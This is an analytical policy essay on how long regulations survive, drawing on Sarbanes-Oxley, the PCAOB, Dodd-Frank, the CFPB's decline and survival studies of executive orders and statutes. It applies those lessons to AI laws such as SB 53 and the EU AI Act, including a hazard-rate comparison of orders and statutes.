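Congress tried to protect the audit board from political pressure by letting the SEC remove its members only for good cause. A small accounting firm and a conservative group called the Free Enterprise Fund sued, and in June 2010 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this arrangement was unconstitutional. The Court assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for good cause, and it held that the two layers of protection left the president too little control over the board. The challengers wanted the Court to strike down the whole board, but it struck down only the limit on removing members, and the board's inspections continued.

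The ruling left the board in place but made it easier for each administration to control. The SEC removed the board's chair in June 2021, a few months after President Biden took office, and asked the next chair, Erica Williams, to resign in July 2025, after President Trump returned to office.

Republicans had come close to abolishing the board a few weeks earlier. In *Saved by the Byrd Rule*, Blocker (2025) traces the plan to a 2024 bill by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, that would have moved the board's work to a new office inside the SEC. In 2025 Republicans put the plan in the budget bill that also contained the moratorium on state AI laws, and the House passed the bill by one vote.

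The Senate's budget rules stopped the plan to close the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). On June 19, 2025, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that the provision fell under the Byrd rule and would need 60 votes, as Flook (2025) reported in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*. The budget effect was small and disputed. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that closing the board would reduce spending by $3.2 billion over ten years but lose $3.3 billion in fees. According to Blocker, the plan would have saved about $800 million after counting the extra taxes companies would pay without those fees to deduct, but that gain was too uncertain to rescue it.

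The funding system Congress chose for the board also helped its defenders. Public companies and brokers pay for the board through fees. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, these fees are not "public monies of the United States," as a group of academics and former board members pointed out in their *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025). That made it harder to present abolishing the board as a budget measure.

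Since then the SEC and the new leaders of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) have weakened the board without Congress. The board postponed its 2024 standards on how audit firms check the quality of their own work. In June 2026 it proposed rescinding some of them, including a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. Two months later, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board planned to close the office that represents investors. The board's 2025 budget was about $400 million. For 2027 it approved $350 million, subject to the SEC's agreement, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). The board still inspects auditors, and a future SEC could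 appoint members who want to do more.

### Dodd-Frank and the $50 billion threshold

Dodd-Frank took much longer to pass than Sarbanes-Oxley and had far less support. Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Obama administration published its plan in June 2009, and Obama signed the law 13 months later. Only three Republicans in each house voted for the final version. The law covers much more than Sarbanes-Oxley, including derivatives, mortgages, the supervision of large banks and the orderly closure of those that fail.

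Trump campaigned against the Dodd-Frank Act, and in June 2017 the House voted 233–186 to repeal much of it. The Senate never took up that bill, which had no prospect of getting 60 votes. A narrower bill passed the Senate 67–31 in March 2018, with support from 17 members of the Democratic caucus, and Trump signed it on May 24.

The 2018 law mainly changed which banks face stricter supervision. Dodd-Frank had required the Federal Reserve to apply tougher standards to every bank with at least $50 billion in assets. These banks had to hold more cash or assets they could sell quickly, go through regular stress tests (simulations of how they would cope with a severe recession), and plan for their own failure. The 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion. It freed banks below $100 billion from most of these duties and let the Fed decide which to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250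 billion. The Fed relaxed many of them in October 2019.

Raising the threshold also had support from outside the industry. Barney Frank, the Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the 2010 law, thought $50 billion was too low, and so did Daniel Tarullo, the Fed governor then in charge of bank regulation. A bank with $60 billion in assets poses much less danger to the economy than one with $2 trillion. But Frank had joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015, and banks of its size had a lot to gain from the change.

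### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had just passed $50 billion in assets when Congress raised the threshold, a change its chief executive had requested in 2015. The bank grew to more than $200 billion by the end of 2021, mostly by taking deposits from technology companies, and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of the bank's deposits. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, and Frank's bank failed two days later.

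The Fed's own inquiry, *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), partly blamed the relaxed rules. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The inquiry estimated that the bank would have been about 9 percent short in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. Regulators would therefore have had grounds to demand changes at least several weeks before the run. Michael Barr, the Biden appointee who led the inquiry, also concluded that the Fed's policy change had made its supervisors less assertive.

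Randal Quarles, who had led the Fed's rewrite of the rules, disputed this account, and his side has a reasonable case. The stress tests the bank avoided would probably have missed its main weakness, because the Fed's severe scenarios at the time assumed that interest rates would fall. Supervisors had 31 open warnings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks, and could have acted under the rules that remained. The liquidity requirement was also not designed for a run this fast.

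The weaker rules probably made the failure more likely, but they were not enough to cause it on their own. The 2018 law is only partly responsible for those rules, because it allowed the Fed to keep stricter ones for a bank of this size. The law turned a Dodd-Frank requirement into a choice for whoever ran the Fed, so the rules could change with the next president without another vote in Congress.

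After the failure, regulators proposed in July 2023 that all banks with at least $100 billion in assets hold more capital to absorb losses. Banks lobbied heavily against the plan, and regulators did not finish it before Biden left office.

### Rules that came late or never

Dodd-Frank left most of its details to agencies. Six years after it passed, agencies had finished about 70 percent of the 390 rules it required, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016). Each unfinished rule gave opponents more time, as the unfinished reporting rule for AI developers did in 2024.

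One of the clearest failures was the rule on bankers' pay. The law gave six agencies nine months to jointly restrict bonuses that encourage inappropriate risks. The agencies proposed a rule in 2011 and another in 2016. In 2024, four of them proposed it again without the Fed or the SEC. The agencies never finished any version. All six had to agree, so any one of them could block the rule by doing nothing, and the law set no penalty for missing the deadline.

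The SEC had more trouble with a rule requiring oil and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. A court threw out the first version in 2013. Congress canceled the second in February 2017 under the Congressional Review Act, but it left in place the Dodd-Frank requirement that the SEC write such a rule. The SEC therefore had to write a third version that was not substantially the same as the second. It adopted a weaker one in December 2020, more than ten years after Dodd-Frank passed.

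Congress removed some provisions with little public attention. In December 2014 it repealed most of a limit on banks' derivatives trading through a spending bill needed to keep the government open. Eric Lipton and Ben Protess had reported in *Banks' Lobbyists Help in Drafting Financial Bills* (2013) that Citigroup's recommendations made up more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier House bill with the same aim. Obama signed the spending bill to avoid a shutdown.

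### How the consumer bureau lost its effect

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Dodd-Frank created, oversees products such as mortgages, credit cards and student loans. Its supporters expected banks to ask Congress to underfund it, so they let its director draw money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress. The amount is capped at 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Dodd-Frank also gave the director a five-year term and let the president remove the director early only for good cause.

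The Supreme Court struck down the limit on removing the director in June 2020, by 5 votes to 4, for reasons similar to those in the audit board case. It upheld the bureau's funding in May 2024, by 7 votes to 2. That funding protects the bureau from Congress, but a director can still choose not to request the money. In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, Trump's first acting director, requested none for one quarter and used the bureau's reserves instead. The bureau became active again under Biden, who replaced the director on his first day in office.

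The second Trump administration went much further in cutting back the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In February 2025 Trump fired the bureau's director, and the new acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop nearly all work and declined to request more money from the Federal Reserve. The administration tried to dismiss up to 90 percent of the staff. A federal judge temporarily barred mass layoffs that March, and in June 2026 an appeals court refused to let the administration immediately cut about two-thirds of the workforce, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026).

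Vought also had a legal theory for refusing the money. Under Dodd-Frank, the bureau's funds come from the Fed's "combined earnings." The administration argued that "earnings" meant profits, and the Fed had been losing money since 2022. In September 2026 a federal judge in Oregon rejected the theory and ruled that the acting director must request the money the bureau needs, according to *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), from the Attorney General's Office of Minnesota, one of the states that sued. Two other judges had issued similar decisions, as Berry (2026) reported in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*. By then the administration had suspended the policy of refusing the money, which had almost shut the bureau in 2025, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*.

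Congress cut the bureau's funding too. Senate Republicans first tried to eliminate it through the 2025 budget bill, but the parliamentarian objected (Hill, 2025, *Senate's CFPB, PCAOB Cuts Hit Parliamentarian Roadblock*). They then lowered the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent. Although the bureau is funded outside the yearly budget, Congress was able to make this cut through reconciliation, by simple majority.

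Courts have kept the bureau open but have not made it do much. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on December 1, 2026, gives the most complete account of its condition:

- It closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of financial companies.
- It dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases.
- It has opened one new enforcement case since changing its priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in the past.
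- It lost 679 employees, almost 40 percent of its staff, between January 2025 and July 2026, through retirements and voluntary departures.
- It has proposed a 67 percent cut in its workforce, which would leave fewer than 600 positions.

The bureau still takes consumer complaints, but it no longer takes part in joint examinations with states. It did not answer GAO's questions about trends in its supervision, so Congress's auditors could measure only part of the decline. The law behind this work remains in force, so the decline is non-enforcement in the terms used for AI policies. Courts can correct it only in part. They can forbid a mass layoff or order an official to request funding, but they can't easily tell the bureau which banks to examine or which cases to bring.

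Vought wanted a more permanent change. In July 2026 he told a House committee that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and asked Congress to limit its funding and powers further, according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. A later president could appoint a director who wants to enforce the law, but hiring and training hundreds of examiners would take years.

In June, Trump nominated Brian Johnson as permanent director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), where Johnson had been a senior official during Trump's first term. Sweet (2026), in *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*, described the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return. A Senate committee approved Johnson on a party-line vote in September (Williams, 2026, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*). On December 7, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still urging senators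 to confirm him (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson*, 2026). The bureau has agreed with its union to hold off on mass layoffs only until the Senate confirms a director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

An AI regulator funded by fees from developers could fail in the same way if its head did not want to collect or spend them. A statute could reduce this risk by making the payments automatic and setting a minimum number of inspections, which a court could enforce more easily than a general duty to supervise. Dodd-Frank also allows state attorneys general to sue companies for unfair or deceptive financial practices, and the FRONTIER Act would allow similar suits over AI. However, few states have the bureau's staff or its power to examine banks.

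### Whether crisis laws should expire

Two law professors, Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia, drew opposite lessons from these laws. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Romano argued that Congress had acted in a panic. She reviewed research on four of the law's main requirements, including limits on auditors' consulting work and the rule that executives certify accounts. Most of the studies gave little reason to expect these measures to improve companies' accounts or performance. Congress had barely discussed this research. According to Romano, lawmakers needed to respond quickly, so they took advocates' ideas, which had circulated for years before the scandals.

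Romano's later essay *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) extended the argument to Dodd-Frank. The public most wants legislators to act just after a crisis, when they know least about it. Their mistakes last because the American system makes statutes hard to repeal. Romano proposed that crisis laws include a sunset clause, so that Congress would have to reconsider them with better information. She also wanted regulators to have more freedom to grant exemptions and test alternatives.

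Coffee replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that reform can usually pass only in a crisis. Millions of investors and bank customers each lose a little from weak rules, so few of them organize, while banks and accounting firms have a great deal at stake and lobby all the time. After a crash, public anger briefly outweighs that advantage. As the anger fades, industry wins exemptions, delays and smaller budgets for regulators, until the next crash. Coffee called this pattern the "regulatory sine curve." He accepted that laws written in a crisis contain errors, but thought a sunset clause would let industry get rid of the good provisions along with the bad.

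Romano's best evidence is Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley. Small companies and regulators spent years on temporary postponements before Congress made the exemption permanent, and a scheduled review might have settled the matter sooner. But some parts of the law worked better than its critics expected. Blocker cites research finding that the audit board's inspections pushed low-quality firms out of public company auditing. That evidence wasn't available in 2002 because the inspections hadn't started.

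Dodd-Frank's history mostly supports Coffee's view that industry wins when few people are watching. The derivatives repeal, the unfinished pay rule and the stalled 2023 capital plan all fit that view. The 2018 law is harder to classify. People who had helped write or apply the original threshold thought it was a mistake, as Romano would predict, but banks also lobbied for a much larger increase than those critics had suggested, as Coffee would predict.

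The Senate's rules strengthen Coffee's objection to sunsets. If Dodd-Frank had expired after five years, its supporters would have needed new legislation by July 2015, when Republicans controlled both houses. They would have had to accept whatever terms Republicans offered or lose the law. Sarbanes-Oxley might have been renewed in 2007, but companies would have had far more power to demand changes.

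Congress did attach a sunset to another financial law of that period, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government covers part of insurers' losses from terrorist attacks. Congress has renewed it four times, with strong support from insurers, banks and property developers. It lapsed briefly at the end of 2014, and the bill that revived it also exempted some companies from a Dodd-Frank rule on derivatives. A sunset seems least dangerous to a law that powerful companies want to keep, but few AI developers would lobby to renew a law that mainly restricted them.

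Romano's concern about poor information applies strongly to AI, because a threshold based on computing power can become outdated within a few years. But Congress can require a review without making the law expire. California's SB 53 similarly requires the state's technology department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier model," and the law stays in force if legislators ignore the advice.

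## Whether faster adoption makes a policy easier to reverse

President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 35 days after WorldCom admitted its false accounts, and the law's main duties still apply to large companies 24 years later. The EU spent three years negotiating its AI Act and then postponed much of it. Neither case fits the common belief that a policy adopted quickly is easy to undo. Political scientists have studied how long executive orders, laws and federal programs last, mostly by comparing which party held power when each began and ended. The main studies do not test whether how quickly a policy is adopted affects how long it lasts, so their evidence on speed is indirect.

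### Executive orders

In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, which here estimates how likely an order is to be revoked in each year, given that it has lasted until then. She found that an order's features and the later political climate both affected how long it lasted. Presidents were more likely to revoke an order when they disagreed with the president who had signed it.

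Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, corrected and extended Thrower's data. They found 20 missing revocations and 65 that the data credited to the wrong president. A bigger problem was that about 23 percent of all the revocations came from a single 1986 order, in which President Reagan canceled more than 360 old orders that his White House called obsolete or inactive. When Lowande and Poznansky reran Thrower's models, they could make most of the effects positive, negative or negligible by changing which other factors they controlled for. Disagreement between presidents was the most reliable predictor of revocation.

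For their own estimates, they used the simpler test of whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. Across nearly 6,500 orders signed from 1937 to January 2021, the average chance of revocation in that term was 11 percent. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher when the signing president's party had also controlled Congress. About 74 percent of the orders have never been revoked. Most revocations came from presidents of the signer's party, and 29 percent came from the signer himself.

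Most orders therefore last, even though a president can sign one within days. But the averages include many routine orders on matters such as pay rates and public land, so they probably understate the risk of reversal for a prominent order on a subject that divides the parties.

Lowande and Poznansky also looked separately at orders that sell property, release secret documents or build something, since a successor cannot easily undo the results. For example, miles of border wall from Trump's first term were still standing after Biden paused construction. Presidents revoked 21 percent of these orders, compared with 30 percent of the others. The classification is rough, since the researchers sorted most orders by searching for phrases in their titles and assumed that agencies had carried out the orders.

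Most of Biden's 2023 AI order would be in the group that is easier to reverse, because it told agencies to study, write or propose things. An order that made the government publish the results of its tests of AI models would have a more lasting effect, because a later president could stop new tests but could not make the published results secret again.

How a president drafts an order may also affect how long it lasts. Thrower, writing for the legal blog Notice & Comment, called this connection ripe for research.

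### Major laws and federal programs

The evidence on statutes is harder to interpret because researchers have counted different things. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined whether Congress later amended significant federal laws. Laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones, which could write laws to protect their preferred policy. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected the chance of an amendment.

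The political scientist Jordan Ragusa found nearly the opposite for repeals. He searched a legal database for repeals of any provision in a list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 (*The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, LegBranch, 2010). Laws passed under divided government lasted longer, though the difference appeared only over a long enough period. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after a law passed and then fell. It was about 25 percent lower while different parties controlled the presidency and Congress, and about 20 percent lower while the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber.

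Both results can be true, because amending a law is different from repealing part of it. Maltzman and Shipan counted amendments that strengthened a law as well as ones that weakened it, so a change like the 1990 expansion of the Clean Air Act would count against a law's durability. Ragusa's measure was also broad, because it counted the removal of a single provision as a repeal. A year after passing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, Congress repealed a minor tax-reporting rule in it, which would count the same as repealing the whole law.

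Ragusa and Nate Birkhead later used old newspapers and reference books to compile a set of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes their main finding, that repeals are most likely when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. Republicans met both conditions in 1995 and repealed several landmark laws in the years that followed, including the Depression-era limits on combining commercial and investment banking.

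Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied programs instead of laws, tracking all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Congress cut, altered or ended programs more often than the researchers had expected from earlier work, and did so at a higher rate after control switched parties. The political scientist Eric Patashnik said on a Niskanen Center podcast that in its first ten years, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing substantially, and about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. He added that about 15 percent of programs ended within 20 years. Programs that survived their first decade were much more likely to continue unchanged.

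### Why some reforms last

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) uses case studies to explain why only some reforms survive. Airline deregulation lasted after 1978 partly because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it. By contrast, Congress simplified the tax code in 1986 and then gradually added exceptions.

On the podcast, Patashnik said that durable reforms create groups with a stake in keeping them, lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse, and divide the reform's opponents. He expects policies to run into trouble when their benefits are spread thinly and a few groups bear large costs right away. Most AI safety laws fit that description. They protect the whole public against rare disasters, so few people will ever notice the benefit, while a handful of wealthy companies pay for it.

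He also doubts that opinion polls taken when a law passes predict much about its future, because people have not yet seen how the law works. Polls showing that most Americans worry about AI may therefore help a law pass without keeping it in force.

These theories explain past cases better than they predict new ones. After the 2024 election, Ragusa argued in *Undoing Past Policies* that two of Biden's laws had a good chance of surviving the next Congress: the Inflation Reduction Act, with its clean energy tax credits, and the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories. His reason was that their subsidies went to powerful companies and many Republican districts. Within months, Congress ended many of the energy credits early and made the tax credit for semiconductor factories more generous. Ragusa was right that Congress would not repeal either law in full. But both laws had organized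 beneficiaries, so something else must explain the different results. The most likely explanation is that Republicans disliked the purpose of the energy credits.

### The AI cases side by side

The table measures adoption from the first public proposal to the signature or announcement.

| Policy | Time to adopt | Time to first serious weakening | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
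| Biden's 2023 AI order | 101 days | 448 days | Voluntary model testing, NIST guidance, rules for agencies' own AI |
| National security memorandum | 360 days | 589 days | Some duties on reliability and accountability, in a new memorandum |
| Chip export rule | Drafted privately | 118 days | No known enforcement |
| White House commitments of 2023 | 78 days | No clear date | The promises, which no one checks |
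| Seoul commitments | Drafted privately | About 9 months, when six companies missed the main deadline | Most signatories' safety frameworks |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Drafted privately | 889 days | Risk reports and a narrower promise |
| Colorado's AI Act | 37 days | 468 days | Notice, correction and human review, from January 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 12 weeks or 20 months | None in 433 days | All duties |
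| New York's RAISE Act | About 9 months | None since the final text | All duties, from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 1,149 days | 755 days | Bans and rules on general-purpose models; high-risk rules from December 2027 |

SB 53 has two adoption times because it is unclear when to start counting. California passed the law about 12 weeks after its transparency rules first appeared in July 2025, but almost 20 months after SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, was introduced.

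Deciding when a policy was weakened also takes judgment. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) records the chip rule as rescinded in May 2025, when the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule, but the text remained in the regulations for at least ten more months.

Only Biden's order, the memorandum, Colorado's law and the EU's law have exact figures in both columns. Of these four, the two that took longer to adopt also lasted longer, but the differences are small. The EU took 31 times as long as Colorado to adopt its law, but waited only 1.6 times as long before weakening it.

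Most of that difference probably comes from when the new president took office and when the laws were due to start. The president ended Biden's order on his first day, regardless of how carefully it had been prepared. Legislators in Colorado and the EU postponed their laws as the start dates approached. The EU had given companies 780 days to prepare, compared with 625 in Colorado.

Colorado's legislature passed its AI law 28 days after the bill was introduced, faster than the White House produced the 2023 order. The law's history therefore fits the belief that hasty policies are fragile. It may look like a slow policy that failed because it was a statute and its duties were to begin more than 20 months after the governor signed it. The EU's high-risk rules are a better counterexample to the belief that hasty policies are fragile.

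### Laws too young to judge

SB 53 is the strongest AI safety law in the table that no one has weakened, but it is also one of the youngest. It was 433 days old on December 6, 2026. Biden's order was also intact at that age, and Trump revoked it 15 days later. Companies' duties under SB 53 have applied for only about 11 months.

SB 53's survival for 433 days is weak evidence of durability, because it is only about twice as likely if the law is sturdy as if it is fragile. This estimate compares two hazard rates, where the hazard rate is the yearly rate at which policies still in effect are reversed. A law with a steady rate of 0.05 would have a 94 percent chance of surviving 433 days. A law with a steady rate of 0.7, which has about an even chance of ending in any given year, would still have a 44 percent chance.

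The risk to a policy also changes with age. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), by Daniel Carpenter and David Lewis, found that US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 were most likely to be terminated about five years after they began work. If SB 53 followed a similar pattern, it would be most at risk around 2030. Ragusa's estimate for landmark federal laws would put the peak around 2035. State laws may behave differently, because most state legislatures need only a simple majority to change them.

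Waiting ten years for better evidence would be harmful in this field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to write and put into practice. It gives the example of rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power used in training. Developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so these rules may miss some of the most capable systems. A law could therefore stay in force for a decade but protect people for only part of that time.

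### What else could explain which policies lasted

Party conflict explains the federal cases well. Trump revoked an order that his party's platform had attacked and replaced a memorandum he considered ideological. Patashnik cites a finding by Ragusa and Birkhead that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only one party supported, even if the vote total was the same. But Democrats in Colorado replaced their own party's law, and Anthropic withdrew its promise without any change of leadership. The size of the vote also did not matter much in the states. Colorado's Senate passed the 2024 law by 28–7 and California's passed SB 53 by 29–8, but only California's law is intact.

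How strict a policy was matches its fate in more of the cases than how quickly it was adopted. The policies that ended or were narrowed include a duty to prevent discrimination, limits on chip exports and a promise to stop training. The milder policies, such as NIST's guidance and SB 53, survived. The main exception is the EU's strict requirement that developers of general-purpose models reduce risk, which the EU left on schedule when it postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

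Heavy penalties do not seem to make a policy vulnerable. The EU's rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule, even though they carry fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, far above SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. A company that refused to report under Biden's order risked a fine of $10,000, and Anthropic faced no fine for dropping its promise.

Whether a legal duty has started to apply matters more than how quickly it was adopted. Colorado's law, the EU's high-risk rules and most of the chip rule had not yet taken effect when officials weakened them. SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models had already taken effect, and both are intact. The mercury limits for power plants also survived after utilities had paid to comply. One exception is the reporting duty in Biden's order, which ended although companies had already answered a mandatory survey. New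 York's law may be another, since it has not taken effect and no one has weakened it.

The effect of organized beneficiaries is harder to test because AI safety policies have few of them. The Affordable Care Act shows how such groups can help a law survive. According to Semafor's *Republicans have stopped fearing the ratchet effect*, Republicans promised to repeal both that law and the Inflation Reduction Act, and they largely failed with the first. By the time they had the votes to try in 2017, millions of people had insurance through it. The Inflation Reduction Act's energy credits were less than three years old when Congress cut them.

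Legislators can deliberately create groups that benefit from a law. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, will give auditors an income that depends on it. The law professors Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, in which politicians protect a policy by strengthening its allies or weakening its opponents rather than by changing formal rules. They also ask when this stops being normal politics and starts to harm democracy. The question matters for AI because legislators cannot predict how the technology will develop, and entrenching a law may make its mistakes harder to correct.

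These explanations overlap. Legislators may give a strict duty a late start date to get it passed, as in Colorado, but then no one is benefiting from it yet when companies attack it. Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor contributes.

### Speed and the form of a policy

Gaikwad and colleagues rank types of rules for governments' own use of AI by speed and persistence. They distinguish rules that help officials see what AI their agencies use from rules that help members of the public find out that AI affected a decision and challenge it. In their ranking, executive action that gave officials information was fast and lasted across administrations. Executive action that gave the public rights was also fast but easy to revoke, while statutes that gave such rights were slow but durable.

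Federal agencies still keep the AI inventories that Trump ordered in December 2020, despite two changes of president. The notice and opt-out requirements that Biden's budget office added in 2024 lasted only about a year. Presidents and their staff could adopt both policies quickly, so speed of adoption cannot explain why only the inventories lasted. Inventories are useful to any administration, while notices mostly create work for it. Congress also wrote the inventories into law in December 2022, for five years.

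The claim that statutes last is weaker. Gaikwad and colleagues cite the EU as an example, but they also report that the EU postponed its high-risk rules and that Colorado replaced its law. Their Canadian example shows that slow legislation can also fail before it becomes law. Parliament considered an AI bill for two and a half years before it lapsed in January 2025, while a government directive on automated decisions, which officials can amend on their own, remained in force.

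A statute can also pass quickly and last, as Sarbanes-Oxley did. But according to Romano, advocates had been promoting its main ideas for years before the scandals, so Congress had more than five weeks of work to draw on. SB 53's drafters could also borrow from companies' published frameworks and from the debate over SB 1047. Quick passage seems less risky when most of the work is already done, so advocates have reason to prepare a detailed bill before they have the votes to pass it.

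### An illustration of speed against durability

Suppose a president can put an executive order into effect within three months, while a similar statute would take two years, and the order is much more likely to be reversed. Which provides more protection depends on the period considered. The following example uses invented policies and simplified numbers.

Let T be the number of years that matter, d the delay before a policy takes effect, and h its hazard rate. If the rate is constant, the chance that a policy is still in effect t years after it starts is e^(−ht). Adding up these chances from the start date to the end of the period gives the expected number of years in effect:

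(1 − e^(−h(T − d))) / h

The order has a delay of 0.25 years and a hazard rate of 0.7 per year, so about half of such orders would end within a year. The statute has a delay of 2 years and a hazard rate of 0.05 per year. These delays are close to those of Biden's order and SB 53, if SB 53's delay is measured from the introduction of SB 1047 to the date SB 53 took effect. The statute's hazard rate is close to the yearly chance that a young federal program ends or changes.

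| Years that matter | Order: expected years in effect | Statute: expected years in effect | Order: chance of being in force at the end | Statute: chance of being in force at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 21% | 98% |
| 5 | 1.38 | 2.79 | 4% | 86% |
| 10 | 1.43 | 6.59 | Under 1% | 67% |

Over 2.5 years, the order is in effect for more than twice as long as the statute. The two are in effect for equal time over about 3.3 years, and over five years the statute is in effect for about twice as long as the order.

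Someone who expects dangerous AI soon, and thinks the next two or three years will decide the outcome, has reason to prefer an executive order, even one that the next president will probably revoke. People who expect a longer transition should put more effort into a statute. Anyone unsure whether the decisive period will last 2.5 years or five should prefer the order only if the shorter period seems at least 69 percent likely.

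However, the number of years in effect is a better measure for some policies than for others. A rule that makes companies secure their models or study risks does some good each year, and much of that good can outlast the rule. An emergency power to shut down a model is useful only if it is in force when the emergency comes. On that measure the statute is far better even at 2.5 years, with a 98 percent chance of being in force, compared with 21 percent for the order. The order does better only if the emergency comes before the statute takes effect.

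The order's hazard rate is also a pessimistic guess. Lowande and Poznansky's average, an 11 percent chance of revocation in the next term, implies a much lower rate. If the rate were below about 0.25, the order would provide more time in effect than the statute even over five years. The real risk also isn't constant, because it jumps when a president from the other party takes office. An order signed just after an inauguration will probably have almost four years before that can happen, while one signed in a president's last autumn may have only a few months. Biden signed his AI order with less than 15 months left in his term.

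The formula treats the order and the statute as equally strong, but they rarely are. A president can direct agencies but usually needs a statute to impose new duties on companies, which is why Biden had to base his reporting requirement on a 1950 law. Over 2.5 years, the statute would match the order if it did 2.3 times as much good in each year in effect. A law that could stop a dangerous release might well do that much good, but one that only required a yearly report might not.

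The comparison also assumes that the statute passes. Most bills fail, and supporters may weaken the rest to win votes, as they did in California. If the order is certain and the statute has less than about a 49 percent chance of passing, the order is the better choice even over five years. A federal AI law would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, and few people would put its chance of passing before 2029 that high.

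Advocates can sometimes pursue both an order and a statute. An order can cover the years before a statute begins, and sometimes it leads to one, as the 2020 order on AI inventories did. In the example, an order that applied until the statute began would raise the policy's expected time in effect over five years from 2.79 to 3.79 years.

An order could also make a statute less likely, if legislators decided that the problem was already solved. In the example, if the statute had a 50 percent chance of passing, signing the order first would be worthwhile over five years unless it nearly eliminated that chance. Over ten years the statute is worth much more, so an order that reduced its chance of passing to less than about 30 percent would do more harm than good.
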